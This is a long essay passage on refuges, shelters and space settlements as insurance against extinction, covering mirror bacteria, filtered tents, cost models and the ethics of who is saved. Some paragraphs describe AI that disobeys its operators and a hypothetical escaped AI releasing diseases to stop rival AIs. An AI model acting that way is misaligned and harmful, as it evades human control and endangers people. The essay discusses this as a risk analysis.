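Most of these proposals assume that the people in the refuge will matter to humanity's survival. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked when that would be true in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (2015). He described a refuge as a bet that a catastrophe will happen, that the people inside will survive it, and that they will then be able to help civilisation recover when nobody outside could. If any of these conditions fails, there is no special reason to build the refuge.

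Beckstead pointed out that the world already has many refuges that nobody designed to save the species. Switzerland has 300,000 communal bunkers with space for its entire population and food for four and a half months. The American company Radius Engineering estimates that 10,000 people on three continents have access to its private shelters. The United States had 59 nuclear submarines in 2014, typically with crews of more than 100, though he questioned whether the crews had the right mix of men and women to repopulate the Earth. More than 100 largely uncontacted peoples also need no modern technology and rarely meet anyone who might infect them. A new refuge makes a difference only if nobody in these existing refuges would survive the catastrophe.

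Beckstead then went through the catastrophes that other writers had proposed. Some would do too much damage for refuges to help. He expected a runaway AI or an alien invasion to destroy any survivors it found, and thought people in refuges would probably not survive grey goo either. Other disasters, such as earthquakes and hurricanes, are too small for refuges to matter. Hanson had assumed that earthquakes of every size occur, with larger ones being rarer, but rock can store only so much strain before it breaks. The largest possible earthquake seems to be not much bigger than the Chilean earthquake of 1960, which was nowhere near a global catastrophe. Climate change and exploding stars could damage the environment for so long that waiting underground would be little help.

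For the people in a refuge to be the only survivors, the disaster has to kill everyone outside and spare everyone inside. Beckstead found only two candidates. One was the cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to spread radioactive cobalt over the Earth. Jebari thought it would make an area deadly for about 60 years. The cobalt takes 5.26 years to lose half its radioactivity, so the radiation would still be at 88 per cent of its original strength after one year, when most shelters run out of food. A refuge with decades of food might therefore be the only shelter that worked. But Beckstead knew of no evidence that anyone had built such a bomb, and earlier analyses had concluded that the cobalt was unlikely to spread evenly enough to kill everyone.

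The other candidate was an engineered disease. Beckstead thought infecting remote peoples would take a special effort, perhaps spraying them from aircraft. He saw a better argument for refuges in the work of the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who believed that modern technology grew out of particular European habits of science and industry and might otherwise never have appeared. If that is right, isolated peoples might keep the species alive but not rebuild an advanced civilisation, and a refuge full of scientists could matter even if thousands of other people survived. Beckstead added that, on Mokyr's view, the scientists might also fail to rebuild it.

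Asteroids, supervolcanoes and nuclear war could also block sunlight and ruin harvests. Grain stores, livestock, fish and wild animals would still provide far more food than any refuge. But people might share it so evenly, or fight over it so badly, that nobody had enough to survive until harvests recovered. Either a secret refuge or an armed gang that seized a grain elevator might keep enough food for its own members.

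If society collapsed without a food crisis, Beckstead thought it extremely likely that more than 1 person in 10,000 would survive. That is over 700,000 people, so a refuge of 150 would hold about one survivor in 4,700. It would add almost nothing to the world's stock of people, tools or farming skills. But its members would already know one another and have food, equipment and a plan, while the other survivors would be scattered. Beckstead considered this advantage and isolation the most promising arguments for refuges. He still guessed that money would do more good if spent on preventing pandemics and nuclear war, on stockpiles, or on ways of producing food quickly after a disaster.

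Jebari's argument doesn't depend on this list, because it concerns unforeseen catastrophes. Beckstead answered that nearly all the known threats do too much damage, too little, or the wrong kind for a refuge to help, and he expected unknown ones to follow the same pattern. That is a fair default, but the evidence for it is thin, because the pattern comes from about a dozen scenarios that a few authors happened to think of. Safety engineers add barriers because such lists have been incomplete before.

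Beckstead's analysis also weakens the case for a survival station less than the case for a bunker. He counted grey goo among the hopeless cases because he was thinking of refuges on Earth. If replicators ate the biosphere but couldn't leave the planet, the Swiss bunkers, the submarines and the isolated peoples might all be lost, and a self-sufficient crew on Mars would be the only survivors. The scenario Yudkowsky worried about is therefore one of the few in which a new refuge, if it's far enough away, wouldn't duplicate an existing one. Beckstead's verdict on runaway AI still applies to a station, since the AI could reach it as well as a bunker.

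### Earth or space

In 2019 the blog *Slate Star Codex* held a contest for "adversarial collaborations", in which two people who disagree write an essay together. Nick D and Rob S (2019), in *[ACC] Should We Colonize Space To Mitigate X-Risk?*, agreed that humanity needed "lifeboats", but one wanted colonies in space and the other wanted sealed communities in several countries.

The advocate of Earth argued mainly from cost. The world's largest office building cost the equivalent of $1 billion and has 6.5 million square feet of floor, enough for 4,000 families at $250,000 each. For space, the advocate scaled Elon Musk's estimate of $100 billion to $10 trillion for a self-sustaining city of a million people on Mars down to 16,000 people. That gave $1.6 billion to $160 billion, which the advocate treated as the cost of transport alone.

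Both figures look too low. The $250,000 per family covers only an ordinary office building, and Nick D and Rob S acknowledged that sealing it, powering it and growing food would cost extra. The building has about 38 square metres of floor per person. A farm would take up most of that, since the crew of Lunar Palace 1 used 30 square metres of crops each to grow 73 per cent of their food. The Mars figure is based on scaling down the cost of Musk's city in proportion to its population. Musk thinks the city needs a million people to support itself, so a settlement with 1.6 per cent of the people can't be assumed to cost only 1.6 per cent as much.

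Asked about the difficulties, William Dempster, the chief engineer of Biosphere 2, said that a sealed structure is essential, but that having to supply its own energy and all its external conditions makes the problem "orders of magnitude more challenging". A refuge on Earth could also face this problem, depending on the catastrophe. After a pandemic, its occupants could eventually go out and collect machines, food and clean water. After an asteroid strike or a very destructive nuclear war, they might have to live almost as if they were on Mars. Their advantage is that they can practise beforehand. For example, trees in Biosphere 2, in Arizona, grew too weak to hold themselves up because no wind had strengthened them, which was only a nuisance because it happened in an experiment.

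Nick D and Rob S concluded that lifeboats on Earth and colonies in space protect against nearly the same dangers. They thought the exceptions were rogue AI and grey goo, which a space colony might survive but a lifeboat on Earth would not. They gave these exceptions little weight, but protection from grey goo is a large part of a survival station's purpose.

In the end, each side conceded to the other. The advocate of space agreed that people should build lifeboats on Earth first. The advocate of Earth thought he had lost the debate because a government could close such a lifeboat whenever money or interest ran out, while bringing thousands of colonists home from Mars would cost billions and take years. This seems a strange reason to give in, since a government could abandon a colony that still needs deliveries just by not sending more rockets. The difficulty of getting the colonists home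 would then leave them worse off without helping the colony survive.

John Schilling, a reader who commented on the essay, gave a better argument for distance. Visitors to Mars would spend about six months on the way, which would serve as a quarantine even if nobody required one. The residents of a lifeboat on Earth would have to keep choosing to stay isolated. Schilling didn't expect a lifeboat to work if its residents came and went freely and planned to shut the doors on the last day. Other readers pointed out that desperate people would try to get in, possibly including a head of state with soldiers and bolt cutters.

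### A station compared with prevention

Another reader, posting as Wency, asked whether the money would be better spent on making extinction slightly less likely than on rescuing a tiny number of people. Randy M agreed that prevention does far more good when it works, but said a colony would protect against almost every kind of extinction at once.

Suppose there is a chance $p$ of a catastrophe that would kill everyone on Earth. Let $a$ be the chance that a station is ready in time, $s$ the chance that its crew then survives, and $r$ the chance that the survivors recover. The station reduces the risk of extinction by

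$$p\,a\,s\,r.$$

With invented values of 1 per cent for $p$, 0.3 for $a$, 0.5 for $s$ and 0.3 for $r$, the risk falls by 0.045 percentage points, to 0.955 per cent. Prevention that cut the original risk by 4.5 per cent would improve the species' chance of survival by the same amount.

It would do far more for people alive today. In a world of eight billion, a reduction of 0.045 percentage points would save an average of 3.6 million people. A station carrying 150 people would save, on average, about a fifth of one person, because the catastrophe probably won't happen and the crew may not survive it. Even if the station cost only as much as Jebari's $20 billion bunker, it would cost nearly $90 billion per life saved. The station looks reasonable only if future people count. If a trillion of them could live after a recovery, its effect is worth 450 million future lives, at about $44 each. Beckstead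 made the same point when he wrote that refuges have an unimpressive cost per life saved but might have an impressive one per future generation.

Prevention is a better choice than the station if the same money would cut the risk by more than $a\,s\,r$. The size of the original risk doesn't affect this choice, because both options remove a share of it. For a refuge on Earth, one should also multiply $a\,s\,r$ by the chance that nobody outside would have recovered anyway, which is Beckstead's main point. The table shows how widely the answer varies with the guesses.

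| Refuge and threat | Ready in time | Crew survives | Crew recovers | Nobody else would | Share of risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station, original guesses | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 | 4.5% |
| Station built decades early, goo confined to Earth | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1 | 34% |
| Station that the weapons pursue | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.45% |
| Bunker, engineered disease | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 1.9% |

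The bunker in the last row is better than the original station in every respect that its builders control, but it removes less of the risk because other people would probably have survived the disease without it. Preventing goo would have to cut the risk by more than a third to match the station built decades early, and that might be hard if it required every government and laboratory to cooperate.

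To include cost, suppose that every $H$ billion dollars spent on prevention halves the remaining risk. Spending $20 billion on prevention would then multiply the risk by $2^{-20/H}$, while a $20 billion refuge that removes 4.5 per cent of the risk multiplies it by 0.955. The two are equal when $H$ is about 300, so the refuge is the better buy only if halving the risk would cost more than about $300 billion. A $700 billion colony on the Moon with the same odds would be worth building only if halving the risk cost more than about $10.5 trillion, even without counting the colony's annual running costs.

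As Randy M pointed out, a station can hedge against several threats, which improves these odds. If the same station protected against five unrelated threats of 1 per cent each, it would reduce the total risk by about 0.22 percentage points. Prevention aimed at only one of the threats would have to reduce it by more than a fifth to achieve the same. But these must be threats that nobody on Earth would survive, and Beckstead found very few of those.

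Prevention also gets harder as people use up the cheap measures, while the station still removes the same share of the remaining risk. This suggests starting with prevention and building the station when further prevention becomes too expensive. But the station that does best in the table is one begun decades early, and builders who waited for prevention to become expensive would probably start too late.

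## 2020 to 2026: shelters against engineered organisms and against AI

By 2026 highly capable AI was in everyday use, and nobody had built a molecular assembler. This was roughly the order Yudkowsky had wanted, but the AI of 2026 was not the protective superintelligence he had hoped for, and it didn't always do what its operators asked. The self-copying threat that people discussed most was now biological, and most people planning refuges in the 2020s had an engineered organism in mind.

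### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth almost always uses right-handed DNA and left-handed proteins. Chemists can already make some of the opposite versions, and several laboratories hoped to eventually build a whole bacterium from them.

In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues warned against making mirror bacteria in *Confronting risks of mirror life*. According to Think Global Health, the 38 authors included two Nobel laureates, some had spent years working towards this technology, and they thought someone could build a mirror bacterium within 10 to 30 years. Katarzyna Adamala, who had once tried to make mirror cells, said in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that she could list the remaining steps, and that none of them relied on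 a breakthrough that might never happen.

The immune systems of people, other animals and plants recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might miss a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check would have similar trouble. A mirror bacterium couldn't digest most of its host, but it could live on some small molecules in blood that have no handedness, such as glycerol.

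Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who ran the biosecurity programme at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, discussed the danger of mirror bacteria with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, in August 2025. He imagined traces of them almost everywhere, so that everyone would live as if born without a working immune system. He didn't expect them to take over the soil, because they would find little food there and couldn't swap genes with ordinary bacteria. If someone released one tomorrow, he put the chance of a catastrophe above 10 per cent but probably not above 80. All the antibiotics made in America, including those for farm animals, would protect only about a tenth of its population, who would need them every day for life.

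Freitas's grey goo replicators would be detectable by the heat they produce while consuming the biosphere. A mirror bacterium would produce less heat because it needs only a tiny part of each body it kills, so people would notice dying forests and animals instead. Mirror bacteria might also spread more slowly than grey goo. Bacteria that infect only plants can take over a year to cross an orchard, though insects and travellers would carry mirror bacteria faster.

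Few scientists now defend the original goal of creating mirror life. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that nearly everyone agrees with the title. Scientists still disagree about where research should stop. Mirror molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Snyder-Beattie thought that most mirror proteins were harmless, but that a mirror ribosome, the machine that would build those proteins in a cell, might be too close to the finished organism.

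The biology is also uncertain. *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language article from kz24.news, reports that British science advisers have pointed out that a mirror structure might help a bacterium avoid the immune system but make it worse at infecting cells. It also reports that in 2026 a scientific advisory board to the UN secretary-general warned of the danger, and the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy to stop anyone from creating mirror life. Scientists and regulators met in Singapore on 28 September. None of these steps legally binds laboratories. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* calls for global rules and for screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

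Snyder-Beattie guessed that the scientists' agreement had reduced the risk by a factor of two to four. He had previously put the chance of extinction from mirror bacteria at 1 to 2 per cent, and now put it at perhaps 0.25 per cent, though his numbers allow anything from 0.25 to 1 per cent. He mentioned an estimate that building a mirror bacterium would cost about $500 million. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult, spent about $3 million a year on chemical and biological weapons, so at that rate it would have needed more than 160 years to spend that much.

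### From islands to plastic tents

Interest in refuges revived after COVID, before most people had heard of mirror bacteria. Members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find where money and effort do the most good, began looking for ways to survive a much worse pandemic. A working group that included Linch asked for technical help with refuges against "non-agentic" dangers (those with no mind behind them). In June 2022, *Fønix* (Horn, 2022) announced a Swedish project to design the "ultimate refuge", mainly against biological weapons.

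That August, about 25 people spent a weekend on the subject at Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford. In *Biodefense Shelters*, Vaniver calls it a "successful failure" because the participants examined the idea, found it worth little and mostly stopped spending money on it. One reason, which Beckstead had also given, was that the world already has refuges. Ships reach the Pitcairn Islands in the Pacific about once a year. If the rest of the world took six months to notice a disease, the islanders would have about an even chance of hearing of it before the next ship landed. Vaniver also asked who in the room would live in a shelter or move their family into one, and nobody raised a hand.

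Vaniver did like one proposal, an island farm under strict quarantine, run by young people doing national service. None of them would have to serve more than 19 months. The most likely funder was the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed shortly afterwards.

This reasoning assumes a disease that dies out without human hosts. Mirror bacteria could reach Pitcairn on a bird and then persist in the soil. The islands and isolated peoples that made a new refuge seem unnecessary would no longer be safe, and people in a shelter couldn't just wait a few months and come out.

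Ulrik Horn, who had launched Fønix, redesigned his refuge for this threat. In *Last Line of Defense*, he proposes a plastic tent with a fan that blows air in through several high-grade filters, one after another. The fan keeps the pressure inside slightly higher than outside, so air leaks out through any small hole instead of in. A strong gust could overcome that pressure, so the tent has to stand inside a garage or a warehouse.

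Horn cautiously assumes that one inhaled bacterium would kill everyone in the tent. If the outside air holds $C$ bacteria per cubic metre, the occupants use $V$ cubic metres of it, and they accept a small chance $p$ that one gets in, the filters must reduce the number by a factor of

$$\frac{CV}{p}.$$

He sets $C$ at 10 million, about the highest count of ordinary microbes he found for a dust storm. Four people would use about 58,000 cubic metres of air a year, which he rounds up to 100,000. With $p$ at 1 per cent, the filters can let through at most one bacterium in $10^{14}$.

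A single filter of this kind lets through at most one particle in 2,000, so in theory five in series should be more than enough. Horn's best evidence is a Cold War test at the Los Alamos laboratory, in which filters in series let through one particle in $10^{12}$ on average and one in $10^{10}$ at worst. Under his assumptions about the outside air, in the first year the average result would mean about a 44 per cent chance of at least one bacterium entering the tent, and the worst result would let in about 58. He is fairly confident that engineers can do better. On most days the air would also be much cleaner than in a dust storm.

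Going outside is harder to make safe. The best suits Horn found reduce exposure by a factor of about 50,000. If the outside air were as contaminated as he assumes for the tent, a wearer using air at the same rate would take in over 300 bacteria an hour. He suggests connecting buildings and vehicles with disinfected tunnels, and going out only when the air is relatively clean.

Horn expected to sell the tent for $39,000, without power or food, for up to four people. He estimates that the materials for a roomier, plainer version for six would cost $46,400, including solar power, a year's food, one suit and equipment for disinfecting the entrance. That is about $7,700 per person, or $850,000 for 110 people. Launching 110 people and their equipment on full Falcon 9 rockets would cost about 21,000 times as much. Horn had started a company to make the tents and was looking for buyers, but he knew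 of no test of a pressurised room at close to the level of protection he wanted.

### Masks and furnace fans

Horn's tents would save at least enough people to continue the species, but Snyder-Beattie wanted to save nearly everyone. His plan combines masks, protected buildings, early detection of new germs, and medicines. The masks and buildings are supposed to keep people alive and at work while researchers develop the medicines.

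He told 80,000 Hours that the right mask already exists. It is a reusable rubbery respirator that blocks 99 per cent of particles, runs for six months on one set of filters and can be stored for 20 years. One costs about $50, and he was fairly confident that mass production could cut that to $10. At that price, 30 million masks for essential workers would cost $300 million, which a group of philanthropists could afford.

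People have to take their masks off to eat and sleep, so they also need rooms with clean air. Snyder-Beattie suggested filling rooms with an invisible vapour of propylene glycol, the chemical in theatre fog machines, which kills germs in the air. In a sealed room it might reduce the germs by a factor of 10,000, but in an ordinary draughty room by a factor of only about 30. For the worst cases he had an idea much like Horn's, in which people might make high-grade filters from the fibreglass insulation in their walls and use their furnace fans to push air through them. About 60 per cent of American houses have a fan strong enough to do this. Laboratories already keep mice without immune systems alive in rooms with filtered air, but nobody had tested the household version, and he was looking for one person to work on it full time.

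His mask and Horn's tent differ in protection by a factor of a trillion. Suppose each cubic metre of outdoor air held a single mirror bacterium. Someone breathing 20 cubic metres a day through the mask would inhale one about every five days. If one is enough to kill, as Horn assumes, the mask would soon fail even in air this clean. If it takes thousands, the mask might be enough and Horn's design excessive. Mirror bacteria don't exist, so nobody knows their lethal dose, and it makes sense to test both designs.

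Food would be a problem for either plan if the crops died too. Snyder-Beattie asked a researcher to assume that every crop died at the worst time of year and never grew again. The United States had about 18 months of food in its supply chains, mostly meant for animals. After that, bacteria that live on natural gas could feed the whole population for 500 years, using about 15 per cent of the country's gas production and 6 per cent of its electricity. Fish farms already use feed made this way. Building the factories would cost perhaps $500 billion.

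### How the shelters compare with a station

Under Yudkowsky's plan, a survival station had to sustain life indefinitely, be able to grow into a new society, exist before the weapons did, and be out of the line of fire.

Horn sees his tents as a way to survive until people elsewhere make it possible to live outside again, not as a way to live indefinitely. The occupants depend on stored food, spare filters and a fan that must never stop for long. Even if the filters worked as well as he wants, a four-person tent in the dust-storm air he assumes would have about a 0.6 per cent chance of letting in a bacterium each year, or about 25 per cent over fifty years.

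The shelters would grow into a society more easily than a station would. A station with 300 people would need centuries to replace the specialists it left behind, whereas Snyder-Beattie's plan tries to keep those specialists alive and preserve their factories and power stations.

Timing is also easier for the tents than for Yudkowsky's stations, which had to be ready within months of a breakthrough. Horn thinks mirror bacteria would spread slowly enough for governments to build most of the tents after an outbreak began, if they had already tested the design and planned production. This is a form of design-ahead with the advantage that every part already exists, but it works only if the plastic, filters and factories are still available.

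The shelters are in the danger zone, with a filter between the occupants and the organisms. This may be acceptable, because a germ can't target a weak point. Snyder-Beattie admitted that his plan was not robust to a combined biological and nuclear attack, which Soviet planners had intended. A self-sufficient crew in space might survive both, if it left before anybody released the bacteria. That advantage has to justify spending thousands of times as much as the shelters would cost.

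Snyder-Beattie also proposed a defence against grey goo. He argued that anything that copies itself has to take in molecules from outside, so defenders should be able to design a molecule that enters the same way and jams the machinery, much as an antibiotic does. He called this the "wrench hypothesis" and described it as speculative. If it is right, Yudkowsky was wrong to think that goo surrounding a refuge would always overcome it, because the defenders could study the goo before choosing a weapon. They would still have to design and make the molecule in time.

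### AI as the source of the danger

Yudkowsky treated AI as the end of the dangerous period, but AI could also start that period by helping people make biological weapons. Attackers have a large cost advantage. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that a researcher had made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, for about $100,000, while the United States had spent over $1 billion on smallpox vaccine. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of scientists, but Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, suggested that dozens of people with expert advice from an AI might eventually do similar work.

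Neither man thought AI had already made this easy. Laboratory work is fiddly, and attackers still have to obtain DNA from suppliers, who can screen orders. But Snyder-Beattie thought even a 10 per cent chance that AI would speed up the development of such weapons justified a crash programme, and he wanted his defences ready in about two and a half years.

An AI could help someone make a plague without being smarter than people, but it would probably have to be much smarter to protect everyone from one. A refuge could therefore become useful years before the first superintelligence, once AI can give a weapon-maker enough help. The danger might also continue for a while after a friendly superintelligence arrives, because designing a germ mostly takes information, while protecting a billion people takes physical equipment, such as a billion masks. Wiblin imagined asking the friendly AI for its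 plan and being told that everyone should wear a mask. Snyder-Beattie worried that a fairly stupid hostile AI could therefore do damage faster than a cleverer friendly one could prevent it.

### The bunker at OpenAI

The best-known AI-related refuge of the 2020s may never have gone beyond a remark by Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI. Speaking to new researchers in 2023, he began a sentence with "Once we all get into the bunker". One researcher interrupted to ask what bunker he meant. "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," he replied, according to an extract from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* quoted on Slashdot. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Fortune (2025) adds that he told the scientists that going into the bunker would be optional.

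Hao relied on people who were present, and it isn't clear how literally Sutskever meant it. His reason was that governments everywhere would want such a powerful technology, so the scientists who built it would need protection. The bunker was therefore meant to keep out people, not the AI. A bunker might help during a brief attack by a foreign power. It would do little against the scientists' own government, which could cut off the power and wait at the door. (A shelter for a company's own staff also raises questions of fairness.)

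Yudkowsky and Beckstead had both thought refuges useless against a hostile superintelligence, and the shelter planners of the 2020s mostly left AI out of their plans. Linch and two others called for refuges only against threats without a mind. Vaniver thought diseases comparatively easy to manage because, unlike an AI, they don't think about how to beat their opponents.

Snyder-Beattie replied that people shouldn't assume AI will be either harmless or unstoppable. He described an AI that has escaped from its laboratory but isn't vastly smarter than people. It expects rival companies to build a stronger AI soon, and might release several diseases at once to stop them, even with only a small chance of success. Masks and clean rooms could then save a great many people. He also hoped that good defences would deter such an AI from trying.

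It is doubtful that the defences would deter an AI. Let $p$ be the AI's chance of achieving its goals if it attacks, and $q$ its chance if it doesn't. It has reason to attack whenever $p>q$. Masks reduce $p$, but $q$ is close to zero for an AI that expects a stronger rival to replace it, so it may attack even if its chance of success is poor. His argument that the defences would save lives doesn't depend on deterrence.

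The survivors' chances would depend on what the AI could do next. It would need electricity and working computers after the people who maintained them were dead, much the same problem as supplying a Mars colony with spare parts. An AI without robots and factories might kill most of humanity and then stop working when the power failed. An AI with enough robots to maintain itself could also send them to the shelters, and a plastic tent with an electric fan would be an easy target. Snyder-Beattie acknowledged that drones and cyberattacks would make defence much harder, and his plan assumes that somebody stops the attacks once they have begun. Drones could not reach a crew on the Moon, but a cyberattack could if the crew's life support took software updates from Earth.

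### A city on the Moon

Elon Musk has long promoted settlement in space as insurance for humanity. In February 2026 he said SpaceX would now build a "self-growing city" on the Moon before building one on Mars. According to NDTV's *Moon Before Mars?*, he said the overriding priority was to secure the future of civilisation and that the Moon was the faster way to do it. Ships can leave for the Moon every 10 days and arrive in two days, while ships to Mars can leave only every 26 months and take about six months. He thought the lunar city might take less than ten years and a Martian one more than twenty.

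About a year earlier he had called the Moon "a distraction", according to CNN's *Musk clips his Mars settlement ambition, aims for the moon instead*. In May 2025 he still hoped to land an uncrewed Starship on Mars by late 2026. BGR's *Elon Musk Has Shifted SpaceX's Focus From Its Mars Base* lists older targets of 2018 for the first rockets to Mars and 2024 for the first crew, and reports that about half of Starship's launches so far had ended in explosive failure.

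The plans have since grown. In July, Musk hoped to take tens of thousands of people to a Moon base within ten years, though he admitted this was rather outrageous when only about a dozen people had ever been there (Folk, 2026, *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna*). In August he told investors about plans for satellite factories on the Moon, after SpaceX's launch business lost $542 million in a quarter (Kovac, *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*). By November SpaceX was competing for NASA contracts worth $10 billion to build a lunar base (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon*). A presidential order of December 2025 calls for the first parts of a permanent American outpost by 2030.

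A factory that sells satellites to customers on Earth is far from being a colony that could outlive them, though it would need some of the same mining and manufacturing. If Musk took 20,000 people with 50 tonnes of equipment each, he would need 9 to 14 Starship launches a day for ten years, at Yudkowsky's old ratio for reaching the Moon. A base that received regular deliveries could manage with far less equipment, but it would fail soon after a catastrophe on Earth stopped them.

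The short trip to the Moon makes it easier to settle than Mars, but also less isolated. If a disease spread on Earth for 60 days before anyone noticed, about six departure dates for the Moon would pass in that time, and few infections would become apparent during a two-day flight. The long flight to Mars would act as a quarantine, but a lunar colony would have to impose its own and maintain it even when its owners wanted to move staff and cargo quickly.

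Zach Weinersmith, co-author of *A City on Mars*, doubts that any settlement will protect civilisation soon "unless AI gets crazy good", as the interview collection *Rebuilding after apocalypse* summarises his view. If AI gets good enough to build a self-sufficient city, its dangers will presumably have grown too. The city would then have to be finished after robots can do most of the work but before anyone builds a superintelligence. This is much like the period that Sandberg, in 2002, wanted somebody to study.

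## Who is saved, who decides, and what is owed to everyone else

Even if Musk took 20,000 people to the Moon, they would be only about one in 400,000 of those alive. A survival station for 300 would take one person in 27 million. Yudkowsky accepted this in his plan, which put saving the species before saving individuals, himself included. He added that he didn't expect the two aims to conflict directly, and that the priority applied only to how a project should divide its resources.

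But the aims do conflict over resources. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that the best programmes it knows save a life for roughly $5,000. At that price, $20 billion, the upper guess for Jebari's bunker, would save four million people. The cost per life would rise at such a scale, but the number saved would still be large. Anyone who spends the money on a refuge instead needs a reason to put the survival of the species ahead of those lives.

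### The last one per cent

Parfit (1984) gives the best-known reason in *Reasons and Persons*, where he compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the opposite. He thought so because the Earth will stay habitable for at least a billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old.

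Parfit expected two groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would count all the happiness that extinction would prevent. Other people care little about the sum of happiness but a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world, and the best of these may still be to come. A station would have to do more to meet this second concern, because a crew that spent centuries growing wheat and mending pumps would keep the species alive but add little to science or art.

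The deaths alone can't explain why extinction would be so much worse. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die anyway if humanity survives, many of them horribly. The difference is that others will outlive them. In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2020) considers the view that humanity is valuable in itself, so people should keep it going whether or not this produces the largest number of happy lives. On that view, a small station that lasts is as good as a large one.

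Other philosophers doubt that preventing births makes an outcome worse. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?* (Roberts, 2025) discusses the philosopher Jonathan Glover's imaginary pill, which makes all existing people as well off as possible but leaves them infertile. In Roberts's version, existing people have a welfare of 10 if they all take it. If many refuse, existing people have a welfare of 8, but a great many future people also live, at 10. Jeff McMahan, whose view Roberts examines, thinks taking the pill would be worse, and that the reason must concern the people who would never be born.

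Roberts grants McMahan that merely possible people matter for their own sake and that a happy life benefits whoever gets it. She says he still has to show that missing out on existence counts against an outcome in which the person never exists. She prefers the "loss distinction thesis", under which a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists there at some time. So the suffering a miserable child would have is a reason not to have the child, but the happiness a child would have is no reason to have one. Her thesis also implies that human extinction, other things being equal, makes things neither better nor worse. Her argument identifies a gap in McMahan's explanation but doesn't prove her own thesis.

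Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if the people it affects could reasonably reject any principle allowing it. People who never exist can't reject anything, so she thinks extinction would be wrong because of the pain, death and distress it causes, not because of the lives it prevents. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply to her and to Frick that their theories don't rule out possible people having a claim to exist. If possible people do have that claim, it's hard to see why couples who decide against having children don't owe an explanation to the children they could have had.

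All these philosophers can agree that killing eight billion people would be terrible, so they have reason to support prevention, but they would disagree about a station. For Roberts or Finneron-Burns, a station saves its crew and perhaps comforts people who would hate to think that humanity was about to end, which is very little for the money. The case for building one depends on Parfit's view, or on the view that humanity has value in itself.

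Jebari claimed that most people see a sharp difference between killing 99 per cent of humanity and killing all of it. Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), using a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people and one that kills everyone. The table gives the share of participants who thought going from 80 to 100 per cent was worse than going from no deaths to 80 per cent, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

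| Version of the question | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| People die, no further prompt | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead | 44% | 35% |
| People become infertile instead | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| People die, but any survivors reach a long and far better future | 77% | 67% |

Most people didn't share Parfit's view until the researchers described a wonderful future. The test was slightly unfair to him, since it used a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, which leaves well over a billion survivors, while his kills 99 per cent and leaves about 80 million. But the answers suggest that people think mainly of the victims.

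In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that 63 per cent of one American sample agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. Another sample ranked it sixth of eight issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The typical American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent, and thought it would have to be 30 per cent before reducing it should be the top priority. These surveys suggest that a government couldn't assume public support for putting a station ahead of hospitals, though they can't show who is right about the value of the future.

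### Who gets a place

In 1841 the ship *William Brown* hit an iceberg, and sailors in an overloaded lifeboat threw passengers into the sea. A jury convicted one of the sailors, Alexander Holmes, of manslaughter. The judge at his trial said that the sailors needed to run the boat could stay, but any others had no better claim than the passengers, and those in equal danger should have drawn lots. This rule gives skilled people priority only up to the number needed.

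Jebari proposes nearly the same rule for his refuge. He would draft people aged 18 to 40 at random, as American courts do with jurors, and pay them a small sum for lost income. They could bring their families. Vetting would exclude people who have strong antisocial tendencies or would react badly to living underground, and people who needed specialist medical care could decline. A small permanent crew of engineers, doctors, psychologists and horticulturalists would keep the refuge running.

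The lottery couldn't manage without that permanent crew. If 3 adults in 1,000 are doctors, the chance that a random group of 150 contains none is

$$0.997^{150}\approx 0.64.$$

A draft is also much harder to justify for a station than for a jury. Jebari's crews would go home after a year or so, but people on Mars might never return. A station would therefore have to draw lots among volunteers, who would be less representative than draftees.

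Choosing entirely by skill can favor the people doing the choosing, because those who decide which skills matter tend to have them. Governments have mostly chosen people by office instead. The United States built a bunker for Congress under the Greenbrier hotel in West Virginia, although legislators may not be the people best suited to rebuild a society. Choosing by office can also separate families. Chief Justice Earl Warren reportedly gave back his pass to a government shelter when he learned that his wife couldn't come.

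Admitting families would keep people like Warren but leave fewer places for specialists. If every couple on a 300-person station brought two children, there would be 150 adults. With three people for each skill, they could cover 50 skills instead of 100.

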